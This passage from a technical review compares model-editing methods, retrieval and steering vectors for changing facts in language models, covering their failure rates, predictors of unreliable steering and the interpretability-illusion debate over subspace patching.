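AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model's design. It worked well on Qwen2.5 3B but succeeded on only 45% of edits to Gemma 2 2B, which rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. That rescaling may break the assumption that a change to the weights adds a predictable vector. AlphaEdit also appeared to fail on Phi-3, but the test itself may not have worked properly on that model, because Phi-3 ranked the new object above the old one 46% of the time before any editing, compared with 8 to 22% for the four models above.

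### Many edits with added vectors

The main steering studies apply each edit on its own or through a separate map with its own scope detector, so we know much less about how steering behaves as edits accumulate. Scialanga and colleagues reset the model after each CounterFact edit when they tested SAKE, so their results don't show what would happen with 2,000 maps installed together.

Separate maps shouldn't damage one another, since none of them changes the weights. The scope detectors are a more likely source of trouble. Suppose that each detector wrongly accepts one unrelated prompt in 10,000, and that these errors are independent. With 10,000 detectors, the chance that at least one accepts a given unrelated prompt is

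1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

Real errors wouldn't be independent. Applying only the closest edit would stop several maps from acting at once, but that edit could still be the wrong one. A detector that seems accurate for one edit may therefore be far too permissive for a large collection.

### Freely generated answers

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested editors on questions that models had answered wrongly. They built a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three datasets and made each edit separately. In Llama 2 7B, six editors corrected an average of 38.5% of the answers, while earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%.

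Much of the gap comes from a practice called teacher forcing. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a test with teacher forcing supplies "Wilhelm Conrad" and checks whether the model continues with "Röntgen", even if it would have begun with another name. Many tests also cut the output off at the length of the right answer, which hides any errors that follow.

Yang and colleagues examined these choices separately, using 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. Each row below keeps the changes made in the rows above it:

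| Test | ROME | Fine-tuning | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, with teacher forcing | 98.5% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Add an instruction before the question | 93.0% | 93.7% | 41.2% |
| Stop supplying the right tokens | 85.1% | 80.0% | 3.6% |
| Have a language model judge the whole answer | 78.3% | 75.1% | 0.3% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 52.8% | 0.0% |

Scores for ROME and fine-tuning dropped most when the model was allowed to finish its own answer. Edited models often gave the right name and then repeated it or added something false. GRACE lost most of its score when an instruction preceded the question, presumably because the instruction moved the hidden state outside the stored radius. SAKE's detector also uses a distance threshold and might have the same problem, but this study included no steering methods.

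In a test of 1,000 successive edits to each of three models, average success across methods was about 9% on freely generated answers. Most of that came from fine-tuning, which averaged 40%, while ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less. But fine-tuning damaged the models so much that they answered at most 20% of unrelated questions correctly. GRACE preserved all the answers to unrelated questions, but only about 2% of its edits worked.

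### The case for continuing to edit weights

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that putting facts in the prompt may work better for answering questions, but argue that efficient weight editing has its own advantages and is still worth pursuing. One clear advantage is that it adds no computation to each answer.

Their later work on fine-tuning gives a stronger defence. Earlier editing studies typically trained a model on one fact until the model learned it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set several times. When Yang and colleagues did this for 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuning method's success rate rose from 75% to 99.7%, and another's from 4% to 90.5%. Training on several facts at a time also reduced the damage to general ability.

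They found that almost any part of any layer could learn the new facts, in line with Hase and colleagues' finding that a fact's location hardly matters for editing it. Their final method therefore changes only a small part of the model, usually one matrix. They tested it on 3,000 edits to each of three models, using freely generated answers:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
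| Their fine-tuning method | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 24.3% | 39.6% |
| WISE | 4.2% | 15.9% | 7.7% |

The method also scaled to 100,000 edits in a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. It succeeded on 99.8% of the edit prompts and 57.6% of their paraphrases, while the average score on general tests fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. This is good evidence that weights can store many new facts.

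However, the main results don't include specificity. A model could keep its score on general exams and still place Lyon in Germany after an edit to Paris. Success on paraphrases was also low on CounterFact, ranging from 12% to 40%.

The low time per edit also depends on making many edits together. To add facts one by one without overwriting old ones, Yang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning again on the whole collection each time. At 0.27 seconds per fact, adding one fact to a collection of 10,000 would take about 45 minutes. Adding new facts in small batches would reduce the time per new fact.

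### Retrieval for facts that change often

The Wikidata collection contains 121,754 new or changed facts from April 2024 alone. At AlphaEdit's speed of about 12 seconds per edit, adding them all would take 17 days, even if the model still worked after that many edits. Fine-tuning at 0.27 seconds per fact would take about nine hours. Retrieval only requires storing each fact with its embedding and removing the old version, without retraining any model.

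Thede and colleagues found that retrieval did much better than the specialised editors on their full collection. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it answered nearly all of the stored questions correctly, which is unsurprising because those questions were in its memory. Its 79% score on rephrased questions is more informative. Accuracy on rephrasings of older questions declined as the collection grew, because similar entries made the right one harder to find.

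Among methods that add no overhead at run time, fine-tuning did at least as well as the specialised editors. Plain fine-tuning worked for roughly the first 100,000 updates and then deteriorated. A variant that moved the weights only a quarter of the way towards their fine-tuned values after each round of updates learned more slowly at first but remained stable over the whole collection.

Retrieval hardly improved answers to questions that combined two new facts. Such a question doesn't name the intermediate subject, so a similarity search often misses the second fact. The system found both facts for only 10% of these questions, and even then the models combined them poorly. Facts supplied in the prompt are also easy to override by expressing doubt about them, as the tests of SAKE showed.

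## When does steering fail, and can the failure be predicted?

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many inputs, either by having no effect or by making the intended answer less likely. Most of the evidence concerns behaviours such as personality traits or willingness to be corrected, not facts. Some properties of the hidden states predict failure before steering, but only roughly.

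### One vector, opposite effects

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of how the effect of steering varies from input to input. Tan and colleagues used 40 sets of questions, each about one behaviour, such as whether a model would accept a change to its goals. For each set, they computed a mean difference vector using Panickssery and colleagues' method and added it to the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

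Tan and colleagues used questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. They measured how far that answer's logit exceeded the other's at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line. If the difference rises from 1 to 5 as the coefficient goes from −1 to 1, the slope is 2. If it falls from 3 to 1 over the same range, the slope is −1, which means the vector steered the model away from the behaviour on that input.

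The slopes varied widely within every set. In many of the less steerable sets, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes, about as many as one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter, A or B, went with the behaviour, so that the vector would not simply encode a letter. Some vectors still worked better when the intended answer was B, and others when it was A. Similar biases appeared for "Yes" and "No". These biases explained much of the variation between inputs in some sets, but in others they left most of it unexplained.

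How well steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on the model. The rank correlation between the two models, comparing how well each behaviour could be steered, was 0.77. Vectors also kept much of their effect when the prompt included instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, but they transferred less well when those instructions greatly changed the model's unsteered answers.

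Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. It had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. They also compared seven formats for the training prompts, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. No format was clearly better than the rest, although different formats could produce almost perpendicular vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

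### Agreement and separation

Braun and colleagues propose two ways to predict these failures from the training activations. One is agreement. Each pair of prompts gives its own difference vector dᵢ, the steering vector v is their average, and

agreement = mean of cos(dᵢ, v)

If the individual differences point in many directions, their average is a poor guide to any one of them.

Disagreement among the dᵢ also shortens their average, v. If all the dᵢ have the same length, the length of v is that length multiplied by the agreement. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, a typical difference was about twice as long as v for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If the differences were equally long, the agreement would be about 0.5 for the most steerable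 behaviours and below 0.25 for the least. A coefficient of 1 therefore takes a smaller step for the least steerable behaviours, which could explain part of their weaker effect, but not why half of their inputs move the wrong way.

The other predictor is separation. Project the hidden states for both kinds of answer onto the line through their two averages, and compute

d′ = (distance between the averages) / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

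where σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations of the two groups along the line. Suppose the averages are at 1 and −1. If both standard deviations are 0.25, d′ is 8 and the groups hardly touch. If both are 1, d′ is 2, and about 16% of each group lies on the wrong side of the midpoint (assuming normal distributions).

Across the 36 behaviours, Braun found statistically significant rank correlations between each predictor and both the average effect of steering and the share of inputs that steering moved in the wrong direction. The two predictors were also correlated with each other, so they are not independent predictors of failure.

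Greater agreement between the individual differences doesn't always mean better steering, though. Adding the same instructions to every training prompt made the differences agree much better, probably because the instructions added the same accidental difference to every pair. A vector from ten pairs then had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all 500, but steering worked no better. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours under one kind of prompt, but not for choosing between kinds of prompt.

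Braun also measured separation along directions that trained classifiers had found, and saw little overlap even for behaviours that steer badly. This is weak evidence of another case where a probe can read information that steering can't use, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 hidden states used to train the classifiers. Each state has 4,096 entries, and with more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate two groups, even if the labels are random.

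### What should carry over to facts

None of these studies edited a fact, so what follows is inference.

The bias towards particular answer letters should mostly disappear, because a factual prompt usually ends just before the object. Opiełka and colleagues found that a vector can encode the format of an answer, so the bias could return if someone tested the edit with multiple-choice questions.

The layer where researchers add the vector determines whether it can push the answer to a prompt the wrong way. At the last hidden state, the shift is the same for every prompt apart from the final rescaling, so a vector that favours Germany on one paraphrase favours it on all of them. The edit can fail there only by being too weak or by favouring some third country. At an earlier layer, the effect depends on the prompt, so its sign could differ between Paris and Lyon. Studies of fact editing mostly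 report success rates, which don't distinguish an edit that did too little from one that made Germany less likely.

For facts, the counterpart of a behaviour is probably a relation or a pair of answers. Agreement would then mean that the difference vectors between German and French cities point the same way for any pair of cities. Agreement would be less informative for SAKE's contrasting prompts, because all the target prompts for an edit contain the same instruction to repeat a sentence.

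The finding about prompts that change the model's behaviour is more worrying for editing, because an edit is meant to make the model give an answer it would not normally give. Consistent with this, Sakata and colleagues found that edits to a person's occupation worked far more often when the new occupation was similar to the old one.

### Choosing the coefficient

A coefficient that is too small leaves the old answer in first place, and one that is too large changes other answers or ruins the text. There may be no value in between that works for every prompt. Suppose that each unit of the coefficient α raises Germany's score by half a point relative to every other country, and that France leads Germany by 2, 6 and 10 points on three paraphrases about Paris. Changing these answers to Germany then takes coefficients above 4, 12 and 20. If Switzerland leads Germany by 7 points on a prompt about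 Zurich, any coefficient above 14 changes that answer to Germany too. A coefficient of 13 changes two of the three paraphrases and leaves the Zurich answer alone, but any coefficient large enough to change the third also changes the Zurich answer. A scope detector can resolve the conflict by excluding the Zurich prompt from steering.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off on a larger scale in *AXBENCH*. They steered Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights towards concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge while the models followed ordinary instructions. A language model graded each response from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

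With every steering method, larger coefficients made the responses less relevant to the instruction. As the coefficient increased, the score for the concept rose and then fell in the earlier layers tested, but mostly kept rising in later layers.

Wu and colleagues tried 14 coefficients for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and reported the score on five others. If they had used the same instructions for both steps, picking the best of 14 coefficients would have made even a useless vector look somewhat effective.

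### A good vector may just be hard to find

Tan and colleagues found that the best layer varied little between behaviours, so they used one layer per model. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) disagree, arguing in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that many reported failures come from a poor choice of layer and coefficient, and that a useful single vector often exists but takes many attempts to find.

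The study covered 20 behaviours, such as being apathetic or describing everything in terms of cooking, in three models with 2 to 70 billion weights. A search program tried up to 50 combinations of layer and coefficient for each behaviour, and a language model graded the results. Every attempt requires generating and grading new text, so the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of attempts.

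Robertson and colleagues measured how well the difference vectors agreed at each layer, using the hidden states at the end of the prompt, and searched only the 15 layers with the highest agreement. On average, this reduced the number of attempts needed to come within 5% of the search's best score from 13.7 to 8.2, and the best score hardly changed. However, it noticeably lowered the score for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour, by up to 10.8 points out of 100.

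Some behaviours remained expensive even so. To explain this, they define

granularity = (average cosine between differences for the same question) / (average cosine between all differences)

Each behaviour had five pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions. If difference vectors for the same question have an average cosine of 0.6, and the average over all pairs of difference vectors is 0.3, granularity is 2. The vectors for each question then point in similar directions, but the direction changes from one question to the next, so a single steering vector has to be a compromise.

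Granularity correlated with the number of attempts (0.44) and with the best score (−0.46). Squaring these figures suggests that it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in each. It can flag behaviours that will probably be hard to steer, but it can't predict how a particular one will turn out.

The study is evidence against the idea that badly steered behaviours have no usable direction. But Robertson and colleagues optimised an overall score for each behaviour, and a vector with a good overall score can still shift the model's behaviour the wrong way on some inputs.

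The same measure might be useful for facts. If the difference between "in Germany" and "in France" is stable across paraphrases about Paris but changes from city to city, a vector computed for Paris alone should do better than one shared by all French cities. None of these studies tested this. Searching over layers and coefficients would also take much more work for 10,000 edits than for 20 behaviours, unless edits to the same relation could share settings.

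### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The main purpose of AxBench was to compare steering with simpler ways of controlling a model. For each of its concepts, the methods that needed training received up to 144 examples. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades,

3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

so grades of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. These are the average scores:

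| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to hidden states) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with low-rank changes to weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Mean difference | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Probe weights used as a steering vector | 0.09 | 0.10 |

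Prompting improved much more with the larger model than any other method did. The mean difference was another direction that worked well for detection but poorly for steering. It and the probe were among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained the concept.

The benchmark may be somewhat unfair to the mean difference. An OpenAI model wrote the texts that contained the concept, while the Gemma model itself wrote those that didn't, so the mean difference includes any difference in style between the two models. Wu and colleagues also tested only two layers in each model, and Robertson and colleagues' results suggest that this is too few for some concepts. But ReFT-r1 was tested under the same restrictions and scored more than twice as high, so the way of finding the vector clearly matters.

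Later work hasn't overturned the finding that simple vectors work less well than prompts. The 2026 benchmark by Appapogu and colleagues also found that no steering method consistently did better than asking the model for the concept. Robertson and colleagues say that newer methods can give strong control by training a steering vector, or a network that produces one for each input, but that these methods take more resources to train and are harder to interpret.

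AxBench tested whether steering could make a model write about a concept such as a bridge, which is a different task from replacing one answer with another. It also did not include prompts in which a user argues with the model. On those prompts, SAKE's vectors still worked, while stating the facts in the prompt failed.

### Does a successful edit show how the model stores the fact?

A vector that makes a model place Paris in Germany may not lie along the direction the model uses for a city's country. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a closely related experiment can succeed even when the edited direction is not the one the model uses.

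The experiment is called subspace patching. Researchers run a model on two inputs and replace one part of the activation, its component along a unit vector v, with the value from the other run:

h becomes h + (v · h′ − v · h)v

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third. x reaches the output only through the third entry, because the first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

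With x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches x′, even though the patch leaves the third entry, the one the network uses, unchanged. The patch takes its information from the first entry, which has no effect on the output, and writes it into the second, which is normally inactive. Patching either of those two entries alone would not have changed the output.

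Something similar can happen inside an MLP. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP multiplies a vector k with 3,072 entries by a matrix W to produce an output with 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of k have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction in k that controlled which of two names the model used to complete a sentence. Patching this direction reduced the right name's lead by 47%. After they removed the part of the direction that W maps to zero, patching reduced the lead by only 14%, and replacing all of k slightly increased it. They could find an even stronger direction after filling the MLP with random weights, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP had learned.

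They then did the same with facts in GPT-2 XL, making "The Eiffel Tower is in" continue with "Rome" by patching from a prompt about the Colosseum. The patches worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part that W discards.

### The link to ROME

Makelov and colleagues prove that every patch of this kind has the same effect at that token as some rank-one change to W. Conversely, they could closely imitate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 by changing k along one direction. The imitations depended almost entirely on the part of k that W normally discards.

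This may explain Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME works in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact. For ROME to work, some part of k must distinguish Paris from other subjects, and some vector δ must lead to the new answer. An MLP can supply that part of k without having stored which country Paris is in. Makelov and colleagues don't regard this as a fault in ROME, because an edit is allowed to change how the model works. But a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer had held the fact.

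### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu (who co-led AxBench), Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" and regard these directions as real facts about how a network represents information. They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, for example, the third entry is clearly the right direction, but part of that direction, too, lies where changes cancel out in the output. Removing that part reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

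The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so the test favours it. Scaling what remains back to unit length doesn't help, because both directions then give 5. The test therefore fails in this network, but it may still work in a real MLP, whose output has hundreds of entries instead of one.

Wu and colleagues' stronger objection is that the experiment on facts fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained to produce "Rome" in one prompt may do only that. They would train on many facts and test on others. They also point out that the patch for names changed the model's actual choice only 4% of the time.

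However, a direction can pass held-out tests and still be misleading. The one in the tiny network works for every pair of inputs, so no amount of new data would expose it. Makelov and colleagues had also tested their direction for names on new names and sentence patterns. They concede that the tiny network could be described equally well in rotated coordinates, in which the misleading direction looks like the right one. They must therefore assume that parts such as MLPs are meaningful units.

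This problem affects vectors added to the residual stream less. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small that all later layers ignored, and a direction they found there for the names kept most of its effect in a comparable test. But an added vector can still work through a silent pathway. In the tiny network, for example, adding (0, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1) also gives an output of 5.

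The difference between the network's own states for 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4), which is zero in the silent entry. A difference between states from real runs can only contain directions in which those runs differ, whereas gradient descent can find any direction that works. Editing with the difference between the model's states for real German and French cities is therefore better evidence about its own representation than editing with ROME's optimised δ, provided that the step is not much larger than the natural difference.

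### Controls for an experiment on facts

For an edit that moves Paris to Germany, these controls would rule out the simplest alternative explanations:

| Control | Example | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | Add a random vector at "Paris" | Any disturbance of this size changes the answer |
| A difference between two other answers, at equal length | Add "in Spain" minus "in Italy" | Any vector for countries dislodges France |
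| Unrelated facts, with the scope detector off | Ask about Kyoto's country and the river in Paris | The vector favours "Germany" everywhere |
| Held-out subjects | Compute the vector without Paris or Lyon, then test it on both | The vector fits only its training examples |

Random vectors are the easiest control to beat because they are nearly perpendicular to any direction the model uses. They had almost no effect in Sakata and colleagues' tests. The difference vector between two other countries is a harder control, since it should disturb the same part of the model's representation without favouring Germany.

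A vector meant to serve a whole relation should be tested mainly on held-out subjects, while one meant to correct a single fact should be tested mainly on held-out paraphrases. In both cases, researchers should fix the layer and coefficient before looking at the test prompts, and report how often steering had the opposite of the intended effect as well as how often it changed the answer.
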